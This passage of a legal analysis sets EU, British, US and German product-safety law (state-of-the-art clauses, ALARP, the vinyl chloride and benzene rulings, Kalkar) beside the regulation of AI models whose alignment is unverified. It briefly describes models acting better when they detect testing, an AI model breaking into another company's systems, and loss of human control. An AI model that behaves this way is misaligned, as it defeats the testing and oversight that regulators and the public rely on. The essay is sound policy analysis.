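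How long this design remains lawful depends on what else is on the market. Some saws detect contact with skin and stop the blade within milliseconds. Such a device adds little to the price of an expensive workshop saw, so a manufacturer would probably struggle to justify leaving it out, given that an amputation is permanent. On a cheap saw, the device might cost more than the rest of the machine, and the Commission's guidance does not settle whether the manufacturer must still include it. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard which doesn't require the device also has the presumption of conformity.

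### When a compliant machine still has to leave the market

The clause determines whether the manufacturer has complied, but a compliant machine can still be taken off the market. Article 45 of the new Regulation covers machines that meet every essential requirement but still present a risk. A member state that finds such a machine must require the manufacturer or seller to remove the risk, or to withdraw or recall the machine. This rule has applied since July 2023, rather than from 2027, and it also covers machines sold under the old Directive.

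Article 45 can't be meant literally, because every bench saw presents a risk and would have to come off the market. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance defines a product presenting a risk as one whose potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use, and a court would probably read Article 45 the same way. A saw that injures about as many people as other saws would then stay on sale, but one that injures ten times as many would be taken off, even if its manufacturer had done everything possible with that design.

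So even the law most favourable to the sufficiency argument limits acceptable risk, though vaguely. As under Article 93 of the AI Act, the authority must produce the evidence but need not prove a breach. It can do this for saws because hospitals and insurers can count the injuries.

The EU can also act against a whole type of machine. In 2012, the Commission required member states to ban metal flail attachments for hand-held brush cutters, after a fatal accident in which a piece of one broke off. It concluded that the guards on these machines could not adequately protect people from flying links, and that blades made from a single piece of metal were considerably less dangerous. The Commission therefore compared flails with other tools for cutting brush, not only with better flails. An AI developer that claims nobody could have made its model safer is open to a similar objection if a less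 capable model, or the same model with less internet access, would have handled most of the same tasks.

### Medical devices have to be worth the risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible and in the same order: design, protective measures, then information for users. Unlike machinery law, it requires them to show with clinical evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient.

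Suppose a manufacturer makes the only heart pump of its kind, using the best materials available, and no engineer can suggest an improvement. In a trial with 200 patients, the pump causes 12 strokes, and the patients live no longer and feel no better than similar patients who take drugs. Under the machinery clause, the manufacturer could argue that it had come as close to safety as the state of the art allows. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the pump would fail because patients would be taking a serious risk for no added benefit.

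The pump might well have passed with the same 12 strokes if it had doubled the patients' life expectancy, because the test sets no fixed limit on risk. It does specify what makes a residual risk acceptable, which Article 9 of the AI Act leaves open.

The rules on missing evidence matter at least as much. The manufacturer must justify how much clinical evidence is enough, and for implants and other devices in the highest risk class it normally has to run a clinical investigation. The pump stays off the general market until somebody knows how often it causes strokes. The manufacturer can sometimes rely on data about an equivalent device instead, but the two devices must match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, which makes this option stricter than the Code's shortcut for similar models.

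Some products under the Regulation have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses that don't correct the wearer's sight. Because they have no medical benefit to weigh against their risks, they must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk for such a product. This is a risk limit, although the Regulation doesn't put a number on it.

A benefit-risk test would be harder to apply to advanced AI. A patient who accepts a heart pump receives the benefit and bears most of the risk. If people lost control of an AI model, many of those harmed might never have used it, and it is unclear how much benefit to users would justify the risk to everyone else. Developers could also claim enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, and the test might then permit almost anything. Trials of a model may also be less reliable than trials of a heart pump, because a model may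 behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

The requirement to show results is easier to transfer. The European Union's July 2026 ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images also covers general image generators that lack adequate safeguards against this use. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A developer that used the best available filter would therefore fall short if the filter didn't work well enough. Step 4 of the sufficiency argument would fail if the law included a similar sentence about loss of control, but developers would need a way to demonstrate the effect of their safeguards.

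### Why the tolerance for saws may not extend to AI

It seems reasonable to let people buy saws that can cut off fingers, partly because everyone knows what a saw can do. The hazards are familiar enough for standards bodies to list, and manufacturers can learn about misuse from past accidents. The danger is also easy to see and mostly confined to the area around the blade. Operators can act on a warning, for example by pushing the last piece of wood through with a stick.

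An AI model with unverified alignment has few of these features. Developers can list some ways a model might misbehave, but they learned of several only when models misbehaved in those ways. A model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them gives no sign of danger. The harm can also reach people far from the user, as it did when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Developers can honestly warn that a model's alignment is unverified, but users can do little in response except supervise the model closely or not use it, and third parties may never see the warning.

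The contrast is not absolute, because machinery law also covers noise, radiation and hazardous dust, which can be hard to notice and may cause disease years later. A crane can also fall on passers-by who have not read its safety instructions. The European Commission expects manufacturers to consider bystanders and children, and the state-of-the-art clause applies to all these risks. The local and visible nature of some harm helps to justify the clause, but the wording does not make either feature a legal condition for using it.

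Many AI failures are also fairly similar to saw accidents. If a coding assistant sometimes deletes the wrong file, its developer can warn users, who can keep backups. Selling such a product with a known residual risk seems no worse than selling a saw. Loss of control is different mainly because of its scale. The machinery rules depend on learning from accidents, and the new Regulation requires member states to report accident data to the Commission every five years. Learning from accidents is a sensible way to identify saws that are too dangerous, but a very bad way to find out whether an AI model would escape human control.

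The Directive's scope offers some support for this distinction. It excludes much of the machinery that could kill many people at once, including aircraft, trains, seagoing ships and nuclear machinery that could release radioactivity if it failed. But other laws cover these products, so the exclusions do not prove that legislators thought the clause too lenient for them.

### Machines that use AI

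The new Regulation has to address AI directly because some machines now rely on it for safety. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French public body that works on occupational risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. If such a system uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour, it belongs on the stricter of the Regulation's two lists of dangerous machinery (bench saws are on the other), and an independent body must always check its conformity.

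One ground for putting a seriously dangerous type of machine in the stricter list is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". Machinery law thus treats a poorly understood risk as needing more scrutiny than a familiar one. But the independent body that checks the machine applies the same essential requirements, and the same clause about what the state of the art allows, so the machine does not have to be any safer.

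The Regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour does not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and that people can correct it at all times. These requirements come close to a duty to keep a machine under control. But the state-of-the-art clause applies to the whole annex that contains them, so a manufacturer that could not fully meet them could still invoke it.

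The July 2026 amendment complicates this by requiring the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to that annex. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules for such systems, including the one on acceptable residual risk. Unless the Commission provides otherwise, the clause would seem to cover the new requirements too. A manufacturer could then argue that it has to approach an acceptable level of risk only as far as the state of the art permits. The Commission could reply that the amendment also requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which has no such clause. It could avoid the dispute by stating in the new rules that a machine whose AI leaves an unacceptable risk must stay off the market.

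## British safety law: reasonably practicable measures beneath a limit on risk

British workplace safety law, like the EU's machinery clause, excuses a firm that can do nothing more to reduce a risk. It also excuses a firm that could do more, but only at a cost out of all proportion to the danger. On its own, this duty would allow very dangerous work, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also set figures for how much risk is too much.

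### The gross disproportion test

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage for miners. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by a legal advice charity, explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The court had to decide what those words meant.

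In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires all employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breach is a crime, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Regulators usually describe the duty as one to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guidance says the regulator does not consider whether a firm can afford a measure, so a struggling company has the same duties as a rich one.

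Taken alone, this is a best-effort duty.

### The limit that HSE placed above the duty

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) considers a general policy close to the sufficiency argument, under which firms would satisfy the regulator by using "state of the art" controls. HSE rejected this as a universal rule, but in its example the rule is too strict, because furniture makers would have to keep their factories as clinically clean as those that make medicines. HSE also objected to relying only on costs and benefits, because that puts no upper limit on risk.

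It combined these approaches with a third, the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. The resulting framework has three regions of risk: unacceptable at the top, broadly acceptable at the bottom and tolerable in between. People put up with a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

| Risk | HSE's figure | Meaning |
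|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | More than 1 in 1,000 a year | Unacceptable |
| Death of a member of the public exposed in the wider interest of society | More than 1 in 10,000 a year | Unacceptable |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | More than 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable |
| Death of a worker or member of the public | Less than about 1 in 1 million a year | Broadly acceptable |

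Even in the broadly acceptable region, employers must take any further measure that is reasonably practicable, though HSE would not usually press them to look for one.

The figure for large accidents comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk its installations posed to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged that risk only just tolerable. California and New York use a similar number of casualties to define catastrophic risk from AI, but HSE also specified how often such an accident may happen.

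According to HSE, the limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, a construction worker's annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. HSE had based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries have much lower risks. In practice, therefore, the duty to take reasonably practicable measures, rather than the limit, determines what most employers must do.

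### What legal force the figures have

An employer does not break the law just by exceeding one of HSE's figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review commissioned by the government, states that the ALARP duty is law, while the tolerability framework is HSE and ONR policy. HSE called its figures "merely guidelines" to be used with common sense.

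The limit on risk works mainly through what regulators decide to allow. If a company's workers face a 1 in 500 annual risk of death and the company has taken every reasonably practicable measure, it has a good defence to a prosecution under the 1974 Act. But an inspector can, without alleging any breach, prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, much as the Commission can act against an AI model under Article 93 of the AI Act. HSE can also propose regulations that ban the activity, and in a licensed industry the regulator can refuse permission.

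Nuclear power shows the difference between policy and law most clearly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has nine numerical targets, each with an upper level that a new facility should at least meet. Only two of these levels are legal limits, and they cap annual radiation doses at 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public. People can measure or calculate a dose fairly directly, and neither legal limit is set as a probability of death.

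An existing plant that exceeds one of the other upper levels may keep running if its operator shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk. Part of the sufficiency argument therefore applies again, but only temporarily, and ONR will consider shutting the plant down.

By contrast, people treat the lower figures as stricter than they are. ONR's lower levels are supposed to mark the point at which further scrutiny is no longer worth inspectors' time, but the Taskforce found that operators and regulators treat them as real targets. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise industry's use of HSE's figures more generally.

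### A worked example

A plant can install a safety system that costs £1 million and would last 25 years. The system would cut the annual risk of death for each of 50 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Each person's annual risk falls by 9 in 100,000. Over 50 people and 25 years, the system prevents 50 × 25 × 0.00009 = 0.1125 deaths on average, which is roughly equivalent to a one in nine chance of saving one life. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which it updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. The benefit is therefore about £255,000, and the system costs 3.9 times that amount.

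An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system at this point. Under the gross disproportion test, the employer has to multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), the pipeline industry's draft summary of HSE's view, states that a measure is not worth doing if its costs divided by its benefits exceed the factor.

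HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor, but its guidance describes rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 public inquiry. Under these rules, the factor is up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for members of the public at high risk.

If the 50 people are workers, the employer has to spend up to about £764,000, so it can leave the system out. If they are neighbours of the plant, their starting risk of 1 in 10,000 is at HSE's limit for the public, so a factor of 10 is appropriate. The employer then has to spend up to about £2.5 million and must install the system.

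The calculation leaves out some things that HSE would count. HSE discounts future benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which reduces the benefit to about £211,000 but changes neither result. A system that prevents explosions also prevents injuries and damage, and including these savings could change the result for the workers. The result could also change if the deaths were from cancer, because in 2001 HSE doubled the value of preventing a cancer death. That would bring the ratio down to about 2 before discounting.

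The result depends heavily on a factor that neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail (2025) quotes the remark in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* to support the Taskforce's proposal to ask simply what is proportionate, a change Nail's law firm had argued for.

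In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government accepted part of the criticism and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, if possible by the end of the year, while maintaining the level of protection. It also promised an expert panel on how the industry applies the tolerability framework. By late September, some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress analysis described by Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

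### The challenge in the Court of Justice

In 2005, the European Commission sued the United Kingdom, then an EU member, over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in British safety law. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to "ensure" their workers' safety and health in everything connected with their jobs, without that qualifier. It allows an exception only for events such as unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control. The Commission argued that British law let employers escape responsibility when safety was too expensive, although, according to the directive's preamble, safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations.

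The United Kingdom replied that the directive did not require a risk-free workplace. It described its system as automatic criminal liability with a narrow defence and pointed to its low number of workplace accidents.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. On the extent of the employers' duty, the Commission had conceded that they need not eliminate all risk, but had not explained clearly what they did have to do. It had therefore failed to prove that the British "reasonably practicable" qualifier fell short of the directive.

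The ruling gives the qualifier only limited support, because the Court did not decide that employers may always weigh safety against cost. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, says the Commission lost because its argument was not clear or evidence-based enough. Still, the case shows that a duty to "ensure" safety in EU law is not necessarily a duty to guarantee the result. This gives an AI developer a modest argument that "ensure" in the Code is not a guarantee either, although the Code requires acceptable risk, which is easier to ensure than no risk.

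### When nobody can estimate the risk

The calculation for the safety system assumed a starting risk of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000 and the system still removes nine-tenths of the risk, it prevents about 1.1 deaths, and its benefit covers its cost without any disproportion factor. At 1 in 100,000, the system costs 39 times its benefit, and even a disproportion factor of 10 does not make it compulsory. HSE tells firms to check how much their results change when they vary such assumptions, but this only helps if they know roughly how wrong the assumptions might be.

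Nuclear regulators have to rely on an assumption of this kind for very low doses of radiation, which is that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert. Dividing HSE's one in a million by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR uses as its lower target for people outside a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The Taskforce considers the target far too cautious. The assumption behind it may be right, but nobody can check it at such low doses because one extra death in a million is too small an increase to detect.

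For most hazards, HSE avoids the problem by starting from good practice, meaning precautions that the government, standards bodies or an industry have recognised. Employers must take these precautions or achieve equivalent protection, whatever their own estimates of the risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must provide one even if someone uses the machine for only a minute. HSE assumes that whoever adopted the practice balanced cost and risk correctly, and it does not let a firm use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against it.

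This makes the duty easier to enforce, but it also ties it to what firms currently do. The Taskforce found that regulators can treat the latest nuclear plant design as the good practice they expect of the next one, even if the risk has not increased. In one case, an inspector challenged the position of a fuel pool in a proven reactor design by citing a lifting limit from Sizewell B, a quite different plant. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design.

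Even the numerical targets can follow industry practice. Regulators lowered ONR's dose targets in 2006 because average doses had fallen, although estimates of the harm per dose had hardly changed.

Good practice helps least with new hazards, for which it may not exist yet. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves its detailed ALARP guidance for such unusual work and for activities that could end in disaster. But where there is no good practice, HSE generally falls back on risk assessment, which needs estimates that are often unavailable for new hazards.

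HSE's 2001 document covers this situation. The less anyone knows about how likely an event is, the more HSE concentrates on its consequences, and at the extreme it assumes the event will happen. If it then finds no "reasonable control measures that one could feel confident would work in practice", it treats the activity as unacceptable and considers a ban. One example is 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and is very hard to contain. Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967, and HSE later supported keeping the ban, partly because industry had alternatives.

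This approach would forbid almost everything if it were applied to every imaginable disaster. HSE therefore normally considers only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, but it makes an exception for very unlikely ones with extreme consequences, such as a severe earthquake at a major chemical plant. Loss of control of an advanced AI model could well qualify, and its probability is at least as hard to estimate as that of such an earthquake. Under HSE's approach, a developer would need to give HSE confidence that its safeguards would work even if the model were misaligned. Otherwise, HSE would have grounds to consider a ban, even if the developer had used the best alignment tests.

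## Toxic air pollutants in the United States: when no safe level can be shown

HSE chose to place a risk limit above the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. In the United States, a federal court decided in 1987 that the law already contained a similar limit. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic air pollutants that would protect the public with an "ample margin" of safety. For pollutants with no known safe level, EPA had instead required the best available technology. This approach closely matched the sufficiency argument, and the court rejected it.

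### How a safety duty became a technology duty

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes cancer that can take 20 years to appear. EPA had no data from which to identify a harmless dose, so it assumed that any exposure carried some risk.

In 1975, EPA saw two ways to read the Act. It could ban all emissions, because only zero would be completely safe, but that might close an entire industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions". Or it could require the lowest emissions achievable with the best available control technology, as long as the cost of closing the industry would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. EPA chose the second reading, which resembles the British test for coal mines but lacks HSE's upper limit.

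EPA expected its 1976 standard to cut emissions by 95%. It estimated that, without controls, each year of exposure would cause somewhere from less than one to 20 cancers among the 4.6 million people living around the plants. Under the standard, that would fall to about one at most. Many people might have accepted that risk, but EPA never said whether it was acceptable.

After an environmental group sued, EPA proposed in 1977 to lower one of the main limits from 10 to 5 parts per million and to make zero emissions a long-term goal. It took no final action until 1985, when it withdrew the proposal mainly because no technology had been shown to reduce emissions much further. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal.

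NRDC lost at first, when a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit found it reasonable for EPA to rely on cost and feasibility (*Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, 1986). Eleven judges of the same court then reheard the case and ruled against EPA. Judge Robert Bork wrote both opinions.

### Why uncertainty did not require zero emissions

NRDC argued that EPA could consider only health, and that it had to ban all vinyl chloride emissions because it could not find a harmless level.

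In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bork, 1987), the court gave several reasons for rejecting this. First, engineers add a margin of safety because they don't know everything about the loads a structure will bear, so a law that requires a margin already allows for some uncertainty. If any uncertainty led to a ban, EPA would have no room for judgement, although the Act explicitly relied on its judgement. The Supreme Court had also held in 1980 that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

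The Act's history supported the same conclusion. The Senate's bill would have banned emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless the evidence showed, on balance, that they were not hazardous. Nobody could have shown this for a carcinogen with no known safe dose, so the bill would presumably have banned all such emissions, but Congress dropped that provision. According to EPA, a zero-emission rule for these pollutants would have ended steelmaking, oil refining and coal-fired power generation, among many other activities. The court did not believe that Congress had intended to end these industries without any member mentioning it.

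The Senate's bill, which put the burden of uncertainty on the polluter, is the closest thing in this history to a duty to verify alignment before release. Congress considered it but chose a different approach.

### Why the best technology was not enough

EPA's position failed because the agency had never decided what level was safe. It had identified what technology could achieve, concluded that stricter limits would cost too much, and treated the result as an ample margin of safety.

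At the hearing, a judge asked EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause certain harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer replied that EPA could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly more than it was worth. People would almost certainly still be harmed at 99, but on EPA's reading the standard would provide an ample margin of safety.

The court required EPA to take the decision in two steps:

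1. EPA decides what level of emissions is safe, meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider only health, and cannot "under any circumstances" consider cost or feasibility.
2. EPA decides how much further to go to provide an ample margin. Here it may consider cost and feasibility, and may set the standard at the lowest level that technology can reach.

EPA can therefore use feasibility to make a standard stricter than the acceptable level, but never looser. If it finds that no level of emissions is acceptable, it has to set the limit at zero, regardless of the effect on the industry. Similarly, under German nuclear law, a plant can lose its licence because it lacks a technique that nobody has.

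In the first step, EPA has to make an expert judgement about which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". It does not need certainty, and the court left the method to the agency. Scientists usually estimated the risk of low doses by drawing a straight line down from the effects of high ones, and Bork acknowledged that the risk at a given point on that line "may have no relationship to reality". The margin in the second step was meant to allow for this uncertainty.

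### What the ruling implies for unverified alignment

Step 3 of the sufficiency argument is that the law cannot require what no method can deliver. The court in effect answered that a polluter can always comply with a limit by emitting less or by closing. A developer that cannot make a model safe enough can likewise restrict it or not release it, so a limit on risk is impossible to meet only if the firm is entitled to carry on.

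The ruling interprets an American statute and binds nobody in Europe, but a developer could easily repeat EPA's mistake when it writes its acceptance criteria under the Code. A developer that accepts a risk of losing control because nobody knows how to reduce it further has done what EPA did with vinyl chloride. By the same logic, the AI Office could insist that the developer first explain why the risk is acceptable, without referring to what current methods can do.

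The other half of the ruling could help developers. A rule that required verified alignment would currently keep every frontier model off the market, and the court was very reluctant to read a rule with that kind of effect into a statute that did not state it plainly. The court also allowed decisions based on expert judgement. Anthropic's conclusion that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" is at least a judgement about risk, which EPA had not made.

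The comparison is less helpful to developers on who makes the judgement, because the court deferred to a public agency with no commercial interest in plastics. EPA also had a rough estimate of the harm, up to 20 cancers a year before controls. Probably no one can give even that kind of range for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### The benzene rule

The court had told EPA to decide what risk was acceptable but not how to decide it. Two years later, EPA did so for benzene, another carcinogen, in rules that the Los Angeles Times (1989) described as the agency's first attempt to satisfy the ruling.

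EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) starts from the person most at risk. The agency models the highest long-term concentration of a pollutant near a plant and assumes somebody breathes it 24 hours a day for 70 years. Suppose lifetime exposure to one microgram per cubic metre adds 5 in a million to a person's cancer risk. If the highest concentration near a plant is six micrograms per cubic metre, the added risk there is 30 in a million.

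In the first step, EPA presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. In the second, it tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which over 70 years allows roughly 70 times as much risk as EPA's first step, although HSE's figure is for deaths rather than cancers.

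EPA chose the 1 in 10,000 figure partly by surveying the risks people already live with, which ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million over a lifetime. It concluded that no single factor could define acceptability. It therefore treats the figure as a presumption, not "a rigid line", and also considers how many people are exposed, how many cancers to expect and how good the evidence is.

The presumption turned out to be quite flexible, as EPA's decisions on four sources of benzene show.

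| Source of benzene | Estimated highest lifetime risk | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | Acceptable; no new rule |
| Storage tanks | Between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 | Acceptable; cheap controls cut it to 3 in 100,000 |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | Unacceptable; new rule cut it to 2 in 10,000 |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | Existing standard kept |

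The coke plants illustrate both steps. EPA rejected the existing risk without considering the cost of reducing it. It then accepted a risk of 2 in 10,000, twice its own benchmark, because it thought the estimate overstated the real risk. The estimate assumed that every plant would run at full capacity for 70 years, even though the industry was already shrinking. Only about 100 people faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more.

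EPA also considered stricter controls for the coke plants but decided against them. The controls would have cost another $6 million a year and prevented about one cancer every 50 years, with no change for the person most at risk, and some of the equipment might not have worked. The court had allowed EPA to weigh cost and technical feasibility in the second step, but not in the first.

For equipment leaks, EPA believed that actual emissions were much lower than its estimate, but it had not been able to produce a better estimate. It roughly guessed that the true risk would be close to the benchmark. In three of the four cases, EPA accepted a risk even though its estimate reached above 1 in 10,000, and each time it relied on its judgment that the estimate was too high.

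That may have been right, because the calculation was deliberately cautious. But this reasoning only works when regulators know whether their estimate is too high or too low. A developer can't assume that its alignment tests overstate the danger, because a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction.

### Technology first, remaining risk second

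Deciding on safety one pollutant at a time was very slow. Between 1970 and 1990, EPA listed only eight toxic air pollutants and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). In 1990, Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and directed EPA to set standards based on technology first and address the remaining risk later.

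The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, bases the required technology on what plants have achieved. The standard for a new plant must be at least as strict as the emission control of the best similar plant. For existing plants, the standard must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants.

Suppose there are 50 plants of one kind. The best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 kilograms of a pollutant for every thousand tonnes they produce. Their average is 4, so every existing plant must emit no more than 4, which means two of the six must also cut their emissions. A new plant must match the best, at 2. EPA may not relax these minimum requirements because of cost, though it may consider cost when deciding whether to set stricter ones. It must also review the standards at least every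 eight years to take account of new technology.

This state-of-the-art clause uses a formula, which avoids much of the argument about where the forefront is. It would transfer badly to AI. Perhaps 5 to 15 developers fall under the Code's systemic-risk duties, so "the best five" might be the whole industry. There is also no measured rate of misalignment to average. And a formula based on the best performers may discourage firms from becoming one of them.

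The second stage addresses the risk that remains after the technology standard is applied. Within eight years of setting that standard for large emitters, EPA must consider whether it provides an ample margin of safety. If the person most exposed still has an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, EPA must "promulgate standards" again.

In the example, if the plants that meet the limit of 4 leave their most exposed neighbour with a risk of 30 in a million, EPA has to act, but it may decide the existing standard is good enough. If the risk is 300 in a million, the technology standard has failed, and EPA has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level even if no plant operator in the country knows how.

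NRDC and a Louisiana group argued that EPA's duty to act again required it to reduce risk to 1 in a million. Their case concerned 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. EPA had readopted its 1994 standards unchanged after finding that nobody near the plants faced a risk above 100 in a million and that two plants were exactly at that level.

The same court ruled for EPA. Judge Silberman (2008) explains in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the statute requires EPA to issue standards when the risk exceeds 1 in a million but does not specify what they must contain. He called the provision "a deliberately ambiguous compromise". Congress had rejected a Senate version with a fixed limit for carcinogens and had written into the Act that EPA's interpretation in the benzene rule would stand, including its use of cost in the second step.

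The court deferred to EPA's reading because it found the reading reasonable, under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The ruling still stands, but judges considering the question afresh would have to decide for themselves which reading was best.

The court also rejected the challengers' objection that EPA had relied on data the chemical industry's trade association collected from its members by questionnaire. A risk limit is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and in this case they came largely from the regulated firms, just as measurements of AI models come largely from their developers.

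No published count appears to exist of how often the second stage has tightened a standard, so it is hard to tell how much protection it adds. The law requires repeated technology reviews but only one risk review for each standard, which is a weakness when knowledge of the hazard changes. EPA later concluded that ethylene oxide, which some of those chemical plants emit, causes cancer at much lower doses than the agency had thought. In 2024 it reviewed the risk from these plants a second time, which the Act did not expressly require, and tightened the rules.

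### The exemption for unavailable technology

The law can require more than technology can deliver, so it allows exemptions for plants the country cannot do without. Under section 112(i)(4), the President may exempt a plant from any of these standards for up to two years if the President determines that the technology to comply "is not available" and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. The President may also renew the exemption.

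Unavailable technology alone is therefore not an excuse, though it would be under the sufficiency argument. Bork used an earlier version of this power to show how the Act fitted together, reasoning that Congress would have needed such an exemption if EPA could set limits below what the best technology achieved.

Since 2025, President Trump has used the power to grant two-year exemptions to more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico, according to *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026). About 250,000 people live within a mile of the exempted plants. Companies applied by email, and in May 2026 the White House was considering more requests.

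It is hard to believe that the technology was unavailable in every case, because the minimum standards are based on what the best plants already achieve. The claim is more plausible where EPA had gone beyond that minimum or acted on the remaining risk. In *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, Buckley (2026) treats the exemptions as part of a pattern of executive overreach. Buckley used to defend EPA's rules in court for the Justice Department and now challenges the government's rollbacks. No court appears to have decided yet whether the exemptions are lawful.

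A similar exemption in a law on advanced AI would be even easier to use. The President could truthfully find that no technology for verifying alignment was available, and governments already treat the most capable models as a matter of national security. Both conditions would arguably be met for every frontier model, so the risk limit would apply only when the President chose not to grant an exemption.

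## German nuclear law: the state of science and technology

In the vinyl chloride case, an American court held that a regulator cannot treat the best available technology as proof of safety. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reached a similar result for nuclear power nine years earlier, when it interpreted a state-of-the-art clause. Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act allows an authority to license a nuclear plant only if the operator has taken the precautions against damage that are necessary in light of the state of science and technology. Germany no longer licenses new nuclear power plants. According to *Constitution and Laws*, an overview by the federal environment ministry (BMUV), the clause now matters only when an operator wants to modify or dismantle an existing installation.

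### The Kalkar case and the three levels of technical standard

In December 1972, the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces plutonium while it generates electricity. A farmer living about a kilometre away sued. The Federal Constitutional Court's *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), a Chinese translation of the full decision, records the farmer's warning that an accident could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer.

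The appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a reactor, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978; abridged English version). To explain why parliament could use such open wording, the Constitutional Court compared three standards common in German safety laws.

Suppose a reactor's cooling system needs a safety valve. Most plants use a design that has worked for 20 years. A newer design has done better in trials, but few plants have it. Then researchers discover a form of corrosion that could make both designs fail in an accident, and nobody knows how to build a valve that resists it.

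| Standard | What counts | What the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Methods that most practitioners accept and have proved in use | The old valve |
| State of technology | The most effective methods that have passed experimental trials, even if few firms use them | The newer valve |
| State of science and technology | What the latest research considers necessary, whether or not anyone can build it | Protection against the corrosion |

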